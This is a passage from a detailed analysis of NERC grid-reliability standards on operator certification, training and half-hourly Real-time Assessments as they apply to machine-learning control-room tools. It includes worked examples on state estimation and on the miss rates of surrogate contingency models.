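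Suppose the city utility installs a learned tool that forecasts low voltages an hour ahead. An operator can be certified without knowing which of the city's substations has its voltage sag first on a hot afternoon, because candidates across the continent take the same exam. Certification also doesn't show that the operator can use this tool, or would recognize a forecast made for a network layout that was rare in the tool's training data. No competency area is specifically about control-room software. The exam could usefully include general questions about how forecasting models fail, but it could not test operators on the weaknesses of one utility's model.

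### Keeping the certificate

Operators renew their certificates every three years by completing continuing-education hours. According to responses in NERC's *Comment Report*, renewal in 2019 required 200 hours for the Reliability certificate, 160 for the combined balancing and transmission certificate, and 140 for each of the other two. These hours had to include 30 on the standards and 30 in simulation.

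ISO New England, the grid operator for six north-eastern states, noted that operators could earn renewal hours only for topics listed in the certification manual, and it wanted credit for courses that a company builds around its own operators' jobs. By its account, a day spent learning the city utility's new forecasting tool might earn an operator nothing towards renewal unless the course also fitted a listed topic.

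An operator whose certificate has lapsed is treated like one who was never certified, so expiry dates matter to whoever writes the shift schedule. NERC plans to move its certification and training records to a new supplier's database on 5 November 2026. According to NERC's *System Operator Certification and Continuing Education Database (SOCCED) Vendor Change*, training providers cannot submit courses for approval for 7 to 10 days before the move.

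### The attempt to replace four certificates with one

In 2019 the committee that governs certification asked NERC to merge the four certificates into one. The committee argued that all operators needed the same base of knowledge, and NERC expected the change to break down "knowledge silos" among them. Over 72% of operators with active certificates already held the Reliability certificate because it was valid at any desk, although far fewer worked for Reliability Coordinators.

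NERC received 39 sets of responses that August, of which 32 supported the scope of the proposal and six opposed it. American Electric Power reasoned that a common baseline was enough because PER-005, which did not exist when NERC created the four certificates, now required employers to train operators on company-specific tasks. For the same reason, Southern Company suggested looking into abolishing certification altogether. It also saw the merger as a way to cut costs.

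Four of the six opponents were concerned only with training hours. The committee's plan set renewal at 140 hours for everyone, down from 200 for holders of the Reliability certificate. ISO New England estimated that, in the worst case, operators across the industry would do over 320,000 fewer hours of training every three years (5,335 certificates at 60 hours each). It also wanted evidence that the silos did any harm. ERCOT had no objection to a single certificate but thought it was a bad time to cut training because renewable generation was making the grid more complex.

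Commenters also disagreed about which exam was hardest. ISO New England considered the Reliability certificate a higher-level credential. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power suspected that operators chose it partly because its exam was more general and easier to pass. The department preferred the combined balancing and transmission exam, which it considered closer to hands-on work.

The proposal never became a standard. The committee that made it withdrew its request because a task force had not finished studying the effects, including the change in hours. Casuscelli (2021), who chaired NERC's Standards Committee, wrote that her committee formally rejected the request on 21 July 2021, which ended the project. The four certificates remain, although the committee that proposed the change left open the possibility of trying again once the task force had a technical justification.

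### Could software fill a position?

PER-003-2 requires a company to staff its positions with System Operators, and the Glossary defines a System Operator as an individual. The earliest definition that NERC could trace, in legislative language that its board approved in February 1999, instead covered "any entity" that operated a bulk-power system or was responsible for operating it. That would have included a company, though probably not a program. The 2005 definition, which NERC's *Definition of System Operator* (2010) reproduces, covered an individual at a control center whose responsibility was to monitor and control the system.

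The 2005 text also included people who dispatch power plants. NERC's *Project 2010-16 Definition of System Operator* proposed removing them, noting that a plant dispatcher controls only their own generators and lacks the other operators' real-time information about the wider system. A program connected to the whole EMS would do well on that test, but it would still not meet the definition, and it could not take the exam or hold a certificate. A company that staffed an operating position with software alone would be in violation at the Severe level.

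PER-003-2 does not limit how much of a desk's work software may do while a certified operator staffs the desk. Automatic generation control already does part of the balancing desk's work.

The standard also sets no minimum number of desks. The city utility could hand overnight balancing to a closed-loop tool, give the rest of the job to the transmission operator and remove the balancing desk from its list. It would still comply with PER-003-2 as long as that operator's certificate covered both functions. An auditor would very likely reject a company's claim that it had no operating positions to staff, and other standards rule it out. TOP-001, for example, requires a Balancing Authority to give its System Operators authority over outages of its control equipment, so it must have some System Operators.

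### The supervision footnote

Trainees need to practise before they qualify, and PER-003-2 allows for this only in a footnote. The footnote lets people without a certificate perform a position's tasks under the direct supervision of a certified operator stationed at that position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for how the tasks are performed.

NERC arrived at this wording in stages. The 2009 draft dropped the original standard's provision for trainees, and several companies asked for it back. The drafting team refused to put it in the main text, arguing that no trainee should be left in control of the grid, but offered a footnote. The first version of the footnote, published in July 2010, applied to uncertified people "learning or observing" the tasks. The adopted version applies to those "performing any reliability-related task", so it also covers an experienced but uncertified engineer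 who steps in for ten minutes. It also says "stationed at" the position where the draft had only "at", which makes it harder to argue that a supervisor across the hall is enough. PER-003-2, the 2018 revision, added only a second footnote, which links the certificates to the certification manual.

The footnote that allows trainees to perform any task under a certified operator's supervision refers to "personnel", which ordinarily means people. NERC (2017) used the word that way in draft text on the definition of a control center, where it equated the "operating personnel" of the three functions with their System Operators. This weakens the case a supplier might make that its tool counts as a trainee because it has no certificate and a certified operator supervises it.

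If the footnote covers only people, a company cannot use it to justify a tool, but it seldom needs to, because the standard does not forbid software to perform tasks at a staffed desk. On this reading, PER-003-2 also requires direct supervision of a trainee but not of a tool doing the same task. If the footnote did cover software, companies would have trouble with programs they have used for decades, such as automatic generation control, because no operator watches each of its adjustments as closely as they would watch a trainee.

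The footnote can still apply to people who build or maintain a tool. Suppose an engineer at the supplier's office sees the city's closed-loop voltage tool malfunctioning, logs in and sets the capacitor banks by hand. The engineer is plausibly performing a transmission desk task without a certificate, and a certified operator who does not know about it is not supervising them. The footnote would be much harder to apply to retraining the model a week earlier, even if the retraining affected the grid more, because it is not one of the desk's real-time tasks.

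### One operator and several tools

The footnote lets a certified operator supervise a trainee only at the desk where the operator is stationed, so one operator cannot supervise trainees at two desks at once. No equivalent limit applies to tools. The transmission operator might have one program forecasting voltages, another proposing switching plans and a third adjusting capacitor banks automatically, with the balancing tool added after midnight. For PER-003-2, the company would show the auditor the same four kinds of evidence as for an operator with no such tools.

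One certified operator supervising many tools satisfies PER-003-2, whether or not they can follow what the tools are doing. If three tools need attention at once and the operator can deal with only one, the company still has not breached the standard. An auditor would find a violation only under another standard, for instance if the operator was so busy that the company missed a half-hourly assessment.

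## Training operators for the job and for new tools: PER-005

NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* (PER-005-2) covers the training that employers must give their operators in addition to certification. Each Reliability Coordinator, Balancing Authority and Transmission Operator must use "a systematic approach" to train its System Operators, which means working out what the job consists of, building training to match, and checking that people can do the work. None of the standard's requirements specifically address control-room software. A company that adopts a new tool must check its operators again only if the tool adds or changes a task on a list that the company writes itself.

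### From a number of hours to a list of tasks

NERC's first mandatory rule on operator training, PER-002-0, required at least five days of emergency training a year, using realistic simulations. FERC approved it in 2007 but told NERC to fit the training to each job. The replacement, PER-005-1, which FERC approved in 2010, introduced the task list and set a minimum of 32 hours of emergency training every 12 months. PER-005-2 removed the minimum. FERC approved that version in June 2014, and it took effect two years later.

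NERC argued in its *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2014) that the 32-hour requirement should be removed because a uniform figure ignored differences in companies' risks. It also argued that a company following a systematic approach would have to work out the right amount of training itself. FERC had already found in 2010 that refresher training was an enforceable part of any such approach. But hours are easy to count, and an auditor who thinks a company provides too few now has to find fault with the company's analysis.

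The task list looks likely to stay. *Operations Personnel Training*, the version from Alberta's grid operator, AESO, uses the same wording for the list and its yearly review, and does not take effect until July 2029.

### The steps and their deadlines

The city utility with the two desks would start by using "a defined and documented methodology" to list the real-time tasks its operators perform that affect reliability. NERC's guidance recommends giving each task a measurable or observable result. In one of its examples, an operator responds to a System Operating Limit violation by applying the correct procedure and bringing the loading back within normal limits.

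The utility uses that list to design its course materials and deliver the training. A supervisor or instructor then verifies that each operator can perform each assigned task. Check sheets or test results count as evidence if they show the operator's name, the task and the date. Once a year the utility evaluates the whole program and makes any changes it finds necessary.

| Duty | Deadline in the text | Severity level if missed |
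|---|---|---|
| Create the task list | None stated | Severe |
| Review the task list | "each calendar year" | Moderate |
| Deliver training based on the list | None stated | Severe |
| Verify operators on their assigned tasks | "at least once" | Moderate, High or Severe, depending on the share of operators missed |
| Verify them on a new or modified task | "Within six months" | High |
| Use simulation in emergency training, if the company meets the criteria | "within 12 months of meeting the criteria" | Severe |
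| Evaluate the program and make the changes | "each calendar year" | Moderate |

Some of these deadlines are looser than they look. NERC's *DRAFT Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet*, from January 2014, told auditors to treat a calendar year as 1 January to 31 December. A company that reviews its list in January 2027 and again in December 2028 therefore meets the requirement in both years, even though the reviews are 23 months apart. "At least once" means that if a supervisor signed off an operator on a task in 2017, the operator needs no second check unless the task changes.

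The six-month deadline is ambiguous because in the requirement the period runs from the modification of a task, but in the severity table it runs from a modification to the task list. If a tool changes how operators work in March but the company updates its list only at the December review, the deadline is September under the requirement and the following June under the severity table. The requirement is the binding text, so a cautious company would meet the September deadline.

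The draft worksheet also told auditors to look for evidence that a company had assessed its training needs, conducted the training and evaluated the results, without holding it to any particular model of training. Depending on the risk, an auditor could leave the requirement out of an audit or review every operator's records.

### Who else needs training

PER-005-2 extended the training duty to three groups outside the main control rooms. In some regions, a utility owns the lines but a regional grid operator such as PJM is the registered Transmission Operator. The utility's local control center carries out the regional operator's instructions. Local staff who can act independently, for example to protect equipment, now need the same kind of program as System Operators, with a task list and verification, but field crews who only do the switching are exempt.

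Generator dispatchers have a lighter training requirement, which is to learn how their work affects the grid. It covers staff at a central dispatch center who turn a grid operator's order into specific instructions for several plants, but not staff who relay an order "without making any modifications". If a machine-learning tool divided a 300-megawatt order among five plants and the dispatcher passed on the five figures, the company could argue that its dispatcher now only relays orders and needs no training under the standard. But FERC required the training because dispatchers must understand terse orders in an emergency, and a dispatcher who no longer works out the split probably needs that training more.

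NERC defines the last group, Operations Support Personnel, as people who directly support real-time operations by coordinating outages or performing assessments for the current or next day, or by determining operating limits. Their employer must train them on how their jobs affect the operators' tasks, but does not have to verify that they can do those jobs.

### Are the people who build a learned tool covered?

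Whether PER-005 requires training for the person who builds a tool depends mainly on what the tool produces. Suppose a model calculates the System Operating Limits for each day. If an engineer reviews and approves every limit, the engineer determines the limits and is covered. If the figures go straight to the operators, the person who fitted the model is arguably the one determining them. The case for training the model's builder is stronger when the output gets less review.

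Someone who builds a tool that recommends switching is much harder to fit into the definition, because that person doesn't coordinate outages, set limits or perform assessments, even if operators act on the tool's advice every day. The closest existing comparison is the staff who maintain the EMS, whom NERC deliberately left out.

FERC had observed in 2007 that the people who keep state estimation, contingency analysis and alarm processing supplied with current data could affect reliability. In justifying the 2010 rule, it recalled that the Task Force on the 2003 blackout had already wanted operators, IT support staff and their supervisors trained to recognise "abnormal automation system activity".

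To settle the question, a NERC subcommittee searched its database of grid events reported since October 2010. By May 2013 it had assigned causes to 208 of them, and 44 had codes pointing to human error or lack of training. On closer reading, the subcommittee found that human error or lack of training had contributed to 10 of the 44. Six of those 10 involved the loss of EMS or SCADA applications, and the subcommittee attributed two of the six to a lack of training. It concluded that EMS staff should receive training but that the evidence did not justify making it mandatory under PER-005.

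Two events in 208 is a weak case for a new rule. The search was also poorly suited to learned tools because it found failures in which software stopped working. A switching adviser that had given mediocre recommendations for three weeks might never have produced a reportable event. FERC accepted the exclusion in *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014) but said NERC should reassess it if later events did not support it.

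Companies have some discretion in deciding who counts as operations support staff. PJM told FERC that no standard job description exists for these employees and asked for reasonable discretion in identifying them. A utility can include its model builders with little downside. A data scientist would probably learn more about the job from an afternoon watching an operator use a recommendation during a simulated overload than from the written task list.

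### Worked example: a switching adviser

Suppose the utility installs an advisory tool on 1 March 2027. When a line is overloaded, or would be after the next failure, the tool recommends which breakers to open or close to reroute power. The utility has to decide how the tool affects its task list, which already includes relieving an overload.

The utility could call the tool a new aid and leave the task list alone, since the operator's goal and the measure of success are the same as before. No deadline would start to run, and the utility would only need to consider the tool at its next yearly evaluation of the training program. The draft worksheet gives this view some support, because it does not count mere rewording as modifying a task. But the worksheet's test was whether a change affected "the task performance or knowledge requirements". An operator who uses the adviser has to know which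 network conditions it handles badly and how to check its proposals, and neither was necessary before.

So a modified task is usually the better answer. The utility then has until 1 September 2027 to verify every operator who performs it. The standard does not stop operators from using the tool in the meantime, so a careful utility would verify them before the tool goes live.

Occasionally the adviser would create a new task. For example, it might propose that operators who have always relieved overloads by changing generation instead split a substation into two electrically separate halves. The six-month deadline is the same as for a modified task, but the utility must also write training materials and decide what counts as doing the new task well.

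The utility could avoid arguing about each purchase by putting a rule in its documented methodology, for example that any tool that recommends an action on a listed task modifies that task. Auditors check whether a utility's list follows its methodology, so they could hold the utility to that rule.

The standard requires training records to show only who attended, the course title and the date. An entry such as "Switching adviser, two hours, 14 June" would satisfy it. If the adviser later contributed to an outage, that entry would show very little about how operators had been trained to use it. A useful record would also identify the version of the model, the network conditions in each practice case, whether the advice was sound and how the operator responded. The utility must keep its training evidence for three years or back to its last audit, whichever is longer.

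### Practising with wrong advice

PER-005-2 requires only companies that control facilities with IROLs, or that have protection systems or operating guides for dealing with IROL violations, to train their operators with simulation. The simulation technology must replicate "the operational behavior of the BES". A simulator that does this but leaves out the machine-learning tool that advises operators therefore complies, even if the operators use that tool on every shift.

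An exercise for the city utility might begin with 1,250 megawatts flowing into the city against a limit of 1,200. The adviser recommends opening a line upstream to push some of the power onto a third route. That route depends on a transformer that is out for maintenance, but the instructor has left it marked as in service in the adviser's data. An operator who first tests the switching in the contingency analysis will see that it overloads other equipment, and can raise generation inside the city instead.

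In a harder version, the EMS shows the same wrong status as the adviser, much as MISO's state estimator did in 2003, so the only clue is a maintenance order or a phone call from the crew. This tests whether the operator will believe a person over two screens that agree, which FirstEnergy's operators did not do. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, suggest that warning people about the problem is not enough.

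Most of the tool's advice in the exercise should be good. If every recommendation is bad, operators will learn to refuse it in the simulator, and the instructor won't find out how they use the tool on shift. The score should include how often operators refuse good advice, how often they accept bad advice, and how long each decision takes.

One planted error is too few to test whether an operator catches bad recommendations. An operator who accepts wrong advice 30% of the time has a 70% chance of catching a single error, but about a 24% chance of catching four out of four if the cases are independent. However, a supervisor can sign off an operator for verification under PER-005-2 after one such test.

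### A model that changes every month

Suppose the supplier retrains the adviser monthly on recent data. The task is still to relieve an overload with the adviser's help, so the list stays the same and the six-month deadline never starts. Between two yearly reviews the model could change 12 times, or 23 times if the reviews fall in January of one year and December of the next. Operators might learn in June that the adviser is unreliable when a particular substation is out of service, but by October that weakness could be gone and the adviser could have a different one that nobody has told them about.

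Ordinary software also changes between reviews, but an engineer can usually describe what an update to the alarm list does and include it in a shift briefing. After a machine-learning model is retrained, the supplier may have to test it to find out what has changed.

Treating every retraining as a modified task would not work either. The utility would have six months to verify its operators on the March version, and by then the supplier would have replaced it six times. A more practical rule would be to replay, say, 200 past overloads through the old and new versions before each release. If the two disagreed in more than ten cases, or if the new version failed in conditions where operators had learned to trust the tool, the utility would brief its operators and verify them again. The utility could add this rule to its task-list methodology without a change to the standard. Engineers would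 have to add simulated overloads to cover network layouts that are rare in the records.

In 2014, PJM told FERC that PER-005-2 was an unnecessary and potentially ineffective way to get people trained. It preferred accreditation, in which reviewers would focus on a company's training program and controls instead of individual records. These reviewers could ask how the training department learns that a model has changed, which no measure in PER-005-2 covers.

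The utility could also ask the supplier to release new versions only twice a year, timed to fit the training schedule. Operators would then have a stable tool and could learn how it behaves. But the model would fall behind as the grid changed, and by late summer its advice might not account for the solar farm that connected in May.

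## Assessing the system every 30 minutes: TOP-001 and IRO-008

At least once every 30 minutes, each Transmission Operator and Reliability Coordinator must determine whether its network is within limits and would stay within them after the next failure. NERC calls this a Real-time Assessment. It may be the easiest of the operator's duties for a machine-learning tool to take over, because the calculation is well defined and engineers can run it to produce as much training data as they want.

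### Monitor, assess, act

Requirement R10 of NERC's TOP-001-6 lists what a Transmission Operator must monitor to detect when it exceeds a System Operating Limit (SOL). Inside its own area, it must monitor its lines and equipment, its Remedial Action Schemes, and any lower-voltage equipment it has identified as necessary. It must also obtain and use data on the same kinds of equipment outside its area where it considers them necessary. R10 does not set an interval, but R13 requires an assessment every 30 minutes. R14 requires the Transmission Operator to initiate its Operating Plan for any exceedance "identified as part of its Real-time monitoring or Real-time Assessment".

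R14 therefore does not apply to an overload that both the monitoring and the assessment miss. But R12 limits how long a company may exceed an Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit (IROL), and a company that goes over that time breaches R12 even if its software never detected the problem.

The Reliability Coordinator has matching duties over a wider area. R4 of NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Operational Analyses and Real-time Assessments* (2020), the draft of IRO-008-3, uses the same words as R13 of TOP-001. When an assessment indicates an actual or expected exceedance, R5 requires the coordinator to notify the affected Transmission Operators and Balancing Authorities, and R6 requires it to notify them again once the exceedance is over. A Balancing Authority must monitor its area but does not have to perform a Real-time Assessment.

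Two organisations assess the same lines every half hour, often with different programs and different models of the network. One may therefore catch what the other misses, unless both rely on the same machine-learning tool.

Several companies objected to the 30-minute interval in comments that NERC collected on a late draft of TOP-001-3, the version its board adopted in February 2015. Seattle City Light wanted two hours or, failing that, 60 minutes, because it thought the shorter interval added too little reliability for its cost. CenterPoint Energy, a Texas utility, agreed with 30 minutes but wanted an exception for events outside the operator's control, such as losing the data link to other control centers. The current R13 sets the interval at 30 minutes and includes no exception.

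### What the assessment must reflect

The Glossary defines a Real-time Assessment as an evaluation of system conditions, using real-time data, that covers both existing conditions and potential ones after a failure. Calhoun and Thiry (2021), in *Real-time Assessments*, reproduced the updated definition. It requires the assessment to reflect "applicable inputs", including:

- load, generation output and interchange with neighbours
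- outages of transmission equipment and generators
- the ratings of lines and equipment
- the known status, degradation, functions and limitations of protection systems and Remedial Action Schemes
- identified limits on phase angle and equipment

The list is open-ended. It includes phase angles because of the inquiry into the 2011 blackout, according to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard IRO-008-3* (2021).

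A machine-learning tool could easily fail to account for the condition of protection systems. Normally, when a tree touches a line, relays disconnect only that line. If the relays are degraded, the backup protection may act instead and disconnect more equipment, so the event to study is the loss of, say, a line and two transformers. A model trained only on single-line failures would miss this larger event, and its output would look no different from usual. An operator who knows about the degraded relays can add the event to the list of failures that a conventional program studies.

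The definition lets a company perform the assessment with internal systems or through third-party services. The third party is usually the Reliability Coordinator, which may run the analysis for a small utility that doesn't own the software. But the definition doesn't limit who the third party can be, so a software company running a machine-learning model on its own servers could plausibly qualify.

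Staff from FERC, NERC and the Regional Entities visited nine control rooms to see how operators perform these assessments, mainly when data or tools fail. Calhoun and Thiry, who presented the findings, suggested that a utility relying on its coordinator ask how it knows that the coordinator has the utility's entire network model and is running all of the utility's contingencies. This would be harder to check with a learned model, because a utility can look up a transformer in a conventional model file but not in a trained network's parameters. It would have to test the model on cases where that transformer matters.

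### State estimation: one consistent picture from imperfect meters

A control room receives thousands of readings, most of them slightly wrong, some badly wrong and some missing. State estimation finds the voltage and phase angle at every bus (a point where lines and equipment connect) that best fit all the readings at once. The usual method is weighted least squares. For a candidate state *x*, the program calculates what each meter should read, *h*ᵢ(*x*), and compares it with the actual reading, *z*ᵢ. It then looks for the state that minimises

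*J*(*x*) = Σ (*z*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ(*x*))² / σᵢ²

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the meter's error. Dividing by σᵢ² gives accurate meters more weight.

Suppose two meters measure the same flow. One reads 100 megawatts with a σ of 1, and the other reads 106 with a σ of 2. Their weights are 1 and 0.25, so the estimate is (100 × 1 + 106 × 0.25) / 1.25 = 101.2 megawatts. A plain average would be 103.

The difference between a reading and the estimate is called a residual. Here the residuals are −1.2 and +4.8 megawatts, and *J* is 1.44 + 5.76 = 7.2. If both meters were working to specification, *J* would exceed 6.6 about one time in a hundred, so the program should flag a possible bad reading. With only two meters, it cannot identify which one is wrong, because both residuals are about 2.7 times their typical size.

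Power flowing into a substation must flow out, so readings on the substation's other lines might imply that this line carries 100.5 megawatts, with a σ of 1. The estimate then becomes 100.9. The second meter's residual is still 2.7 times its typical size, while the other two residuals are 1.2 and 0.5 times theirs. The second meter is now clearly the most likely to be wrong, although many programs discard a reading only when this ratio passes about three.

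The method depends on having more readings than the estimate requires. If only one meter gives information about a flow, the estimate equals the reading and the residual is always zero, however wrong the meter is.

A learned estimator, trained on past states of the network, can estimate the network's full state from fewer readings. But it fills the gaps with what was usual in its training data, and the state that matters most to an operator may be an unusual one. It can also produce an estimate without calculating residuals, so a control room that adopts one should calculate them separately by comparing each meter's actual reading with what it should read in the estimated state.

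### Contingency analysis: what the next failure would do

Contingency analysis starts from the estimated state. The program removes one line, transformer or generator from the model, recalculates the flows and voltages, compares them with the limits, and repeats this for the next item on its list.

Suppose line A carries 300 megawatts, line B carries 400, and half of B's flow would move to A if B tripped. A would then carry 300 + 0.5 × 400 = 500 megawatts, against a rating of 480. Line A is well within its rating now, so operators can find the problem only by calculating what would happen if B tripped.

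To remove the overload in advance, the operator must cut the flow that line A would carry after the failure by 20 megawatts. Shifting generation from a plant on one side of the line to a plant on the other might reduce that flow by 0.25 megawatts per megawatt shifted. The operator then needs to shift 20 / 0.25 = 80 megawatts. If the reduction were actually 0.20 megawatts per megawatt shifted, the same 80 megawatts would remove only 16, and line A would still reach 484 megawatts after the failure.

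Factors like 0.5 and 0.25 are linear approximations. They are quick to use but leave out voltage, so most programs solve the full non-linear power-flow equations at least for the contingencies that look dangerous. The program refines its estimate repeatedly until power balances at every bus. Sometimes the estimates never settle on an answer, which may mean that the network would be unstable after that failure or only that the calculation went wrong.

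Conventional programs also miss overloads. In a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report, *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) noted that modelling errors can cause false alarms or, worse, hide a condition that needs action. They also found that companies quite often set their limits with one kind of model and check for violations with another. The studies used to set the limits typically treat a substation as a single point, while the real-time program represents each breaker separately.

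### Does anyone have to look at the result?

R13 requires a Transmission Operator to "ensure that a Real-time Assessment is performed" but does not specify who performs it. The assessment could plausibly be the program's run, in which case a log of solved runs would prove compliance, or a person's evaluation of the program's output.

The main support for the first reading is NERC's *Compliance Implementation Guidance Real-time Assessment* (2017). NERC and the Regional Entities endorsed it, so their staff give its examples deference in audits, although it cannot change a requirement. It addresses the previous versions of the standards, but the wording of R13 has not changed. It says the requirement does not mandate how to perform the evaluation, and it accepts logs showing valid contingency-analysis solutions at least every 30 minutes. Its examples of evidence mention a review only for companies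 that run their studies by hand, which may use a manual log of when they "completed and reviewed" the studies as supplementary evidence.

A company may also offer the absence of alarms as evidence that the program was running, if the program raises an alarm when it is unavailable. But a frozen program may raise no alarm, as happened at FirstEnergy in 2003, so a timestamped log of solved runs is much better evidence.

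Hunter, one of ReliabilityFirst's principal technical auditors, took the second view in *Get Control of Yourself*, a column for its newsletter. She described the assessment as a "(human) assessment" of what state estimation and contingency analysis provide, along with other information, which in her view is why it must still take place when the software is down. She added that "simply running the studies isn't enough" and that a company should define what it expects its operators to review.

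Hunter's column has no formal standing, but the 2017 guidance partly supports her. In it, NERC says the assessment's main purpose is to give System Operators situational awareness. Under the guidance, if a third party performs the assessment, the company's operators should see the results or have some arrangement for being alerted to them. It would be odd not to expect the same when the company performs the assessment itself.

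While NERC was drafting R13, the Northeast Power Coordinating Council, a Regional Entity, worried about the second reading. It commented that "an operator will be obligated to perform the assessment" and suggested letting the Operating Plan describe how to do it. The published rationale for R13 listed instructions for performing the assessment among the things an Operating Plan should contain, but the requirement left unclear whether a person has to take part.

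The choice affects what a company must show an auditor, and which requirement it breaches if something goes wrong.

| | The run is the assessment | A person's evaluation is the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for each half-hour | Time-stamped log of a valid solution | The same log, and an operator's entry or acknowledgement |
| Evidence of method | Records that the program was available and was receiving real-time data | A written list of what operators review, and records of what they did about it |
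| Learned tool with nobody reading the output | Could comply, if it reflects the required inputs | Does not comply |
| The program reports an overload and nobody reads it | R13 met; R14 breached if nothing initiates the Operating Plan | R13 breached; whether R14 applies is arguable |

The last row shows that the first reading is less favorable to companies than it appears. If the program's run is the assessment, then an overload on its results screen has been "identified", and the company had to initiate its Operating Plan. Failing to do so is a Severe violation of R14. A company cannot easily claim that the run alone was its assessment and also that nobody had identified the overload. On the second reading, a company that leaves the result unread has missed an assessment, and one missed half-hour in a day is only a Lower violation of R13.

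The first reading is probably the stronger one in a dispute, given the wording of R13 and the endorsed guidance. But under that reading, Imperial Irrigation District would have passed in 2011, when its contingency analysis predicted the transformer overload and the operator was not watching the display. That is a good reason for a company to follow Hunter's advice even if the standard doesn't require it. An operator who has to click "reviewed" 48 times a day may not check the results carefully, though, so the list of things to check should be short: new overloads, contingencies that failed to solve, and large changes since the last run.

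### Replacing the calculation with a learned one

Engineers can train a model, called a surrogate, on many solved power flows so that it estimates the flows after a failure directly, without a conventional solver's repeated steps. The surrogate can replace the solver or act as a screen that picks out the dangerous contingencies for the solver to analyze.

The extra speed may not help much with a standard list of contingencies. A program that solves 2,000 contingencies one at a time in 30 minutes has 0.9 seconds for each, and companies can divide the work among many processors. The case for speed is stronger for pairs of failures, because 2,000 items form 1,999,000 possible pairs, and a program would have to solve about 1,110 a second to cover them all in half an hour. It is also stronger for stability, where a conventional program has to simulate how generators swing in the seconds after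 a fault.

Cassiadoro and colleagues proposed a more limited use, in which a learned tool would run alongside the conventional contingency analysis. Engineers would train it on offline studies to estimate how likely a reported violation was to be real, which would help operators dismiss false alarms. But because the tool would only score reported violations, it could not find any that the conventional program missed. Cassiadoro and colleagues also wrote that, despite a massive amount of research on machine learning for the grid, they knew of very little that anyone had validated and deployed on a live system.

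Researchers commonly test surrogates on published networks such as the IEEE 118-bus case, which is far smaller than the model a large Reliability Coordinator uses, and report an average error. A surrogate with a low average error can still miss many overloads. For example, if its errors on line A are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 megawatts, its average error is about 8 megawatts, or 1.6% of the 500 megawatts that A would carry if B tripped. With a true flow of 500 megawatts and a rating of 480, the surrogate would miss the overload 2.3% of the time. With a true flow of 485, it would miss it 31% of the time.

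The company can reduce these misses by having the surrogate flag anything above 460 megawatts. It would then miss about 0.6% of the overloads at 485 megawatts and roughly one in 30,000 of those at 500, but it would also flag many more harmless contingencies.

An overall miss rate can also hide a concentration of misses. If one violation in forty occurs while a particular transformer is out for maintenance, a surrogate could miss 20% of those violations and 0.5% of the rest, and still have an overall miss rate of about 1%. Operators on shift during that maintenance would be relying on a tool that misses far more violations than the overall rate suggests. A supplier should therefore report misses separately for each important outage, including those that are rare in the records.

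A surrogate also returns an answer for every contingency, including those a conventional solver could not solve. Hunter recommended that companies have a documented process for finding out why a contingency failed to solve. If the surrogate returns a plausible flow for one of these contingencies, nobody has a reason to start that process.

Some surrogates are much easier to check than others. If the model outputs the voltage and angle at every bus, the control room can put those values into the power-flow equations and measure the power imbalance. This takes much less work than solving the equations, so a program could do it for every contingency and send the poor answers to a conventional solver. Close to voltage collapse, though, an answer with a small imbalance can still have a large voltage error. The control room can't run this check on a model that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe".

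### A worked case: five misses a day

Suppose the city utility uses a surrogate to screen 2,000 contingencies 48 times a day. In 0.5% of the cases, the contingency would violate a limit. The surrogate misses 1% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the safe cases.

| | Per run | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Contingencies screened | 2,000 | 96,000 |
| True violations | 10 | 480 |
| True violations flagged | 9.9 | 475 |
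| True violations missed | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Safe cases wrongly flagged | 40 | 1,910 |
| Cases passed to the conventional solver | 50 | 2,386 |

The conventional solver now solves 50 cases per run instead of 2,000. It will clear the 40 false alarms and accurately calculate the size of the 10 or so real overloads. It will not catch any of the roughly five violations a day that the surrogate missed, because it never receives those cases.

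These misses matter more if they repeat. The same overload usually appears in several runs in a row, since the network changes little in half an hour. A trained model generally produces nearly the same output for nearly the same input, so the five misses are more likely to be one violation that stays hidden for two and a half hours than five violations that each stay hidden for half an hour. If the surrogate's errors were independent from run to run, the next run would almost always catch what the last one missed, and two consecutive misses of the same violation would occur only about once every three weeks.

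A missed violation does harm only if the corresponding failure then happens. If each item on the list trips once a year on average, and each miss leaves the operator unaware for half an hour, the utility's roughly 1,750 misses a year would lead to an unforeseen overload about once in ten years. Even then, the operator might have time to relieve it, because lines can usually carry more than their normal rating for a short while. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since heat and storms make overloads and line failures more likely at the same time.

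In each run, the utility could send the conventional solver a random 100 of the contingencies that the surrogate passed as safe. This would catch about one miss every four days, which is too few to protect the network but enough over several months to check whether the miss rate is really 1%. A better arrangement is to solve all 2,000 conventionally every half hour and run the surrogate every minute or two in between. The next full run would then catch any miss. The conventional run could also serve as evidence for R13, so the utility would not have to persuade an auditor that the surrogate's output counts as an assessment.

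If the utility did rely on the surrogate alone, a miss would be hard to penalise under the text of the standard. The log would contain a solved run for every half hour, which satisfies R13 on the first reading, and R14 would not apply because nothing had identified the overload. An auditor could still argue that the screen was not a real evaluation of conditions after a failure, or that the utility had departed from its Reliability Coordinator's SOL methodology, which R25 requires it to use. NERC lists contingency sets and reporting thresholds among the evidence for R25. A coordinator could therefore control how its utilities use surrogates by putting conditions in its methodology, such as a maximum miss rate or a full conventional run every half hour, without waiting for NERC to change TOP-001. Responsibility for the damage if a missed limit leads to an outage is a separate question.

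The utility may also find it difficult to reconstruct a miss afterwards. A log of solved runs does not contain the data that went into them, and the utility has to keep the log for only 30 days, compared with 12 months for its R14 evidence. To check whether the surrogate missed something, engineers would have to solve the same cases conventionally, using the estimated state of the network, the list of contingencies and the version of the model from each run. At 48 runs a day, keeping this data for 30 days would mean storing 1,440 snapshots.

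## Checking data, analysis and alarms: TOP-010 and IRO-018

A control room can finish its half-hourly assessment on time and still get the wrong answer if a meter has frozen or a program has failed to solve. NERC addresses this problem in TOP-010-1(i), which applies to Transmission Operators and Balancing Authorities, and IRO-018-1(i), which applies to Reliability Coordinators. Neither standard mentions machine learning, but both require companies to judge the quality of the analysis behind their assessments, and some learned tools are part of that analysis.

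| Duty | Reliability Coordinator | Transmission Operator | Balancing Authority | Risk factor | How long to keep evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
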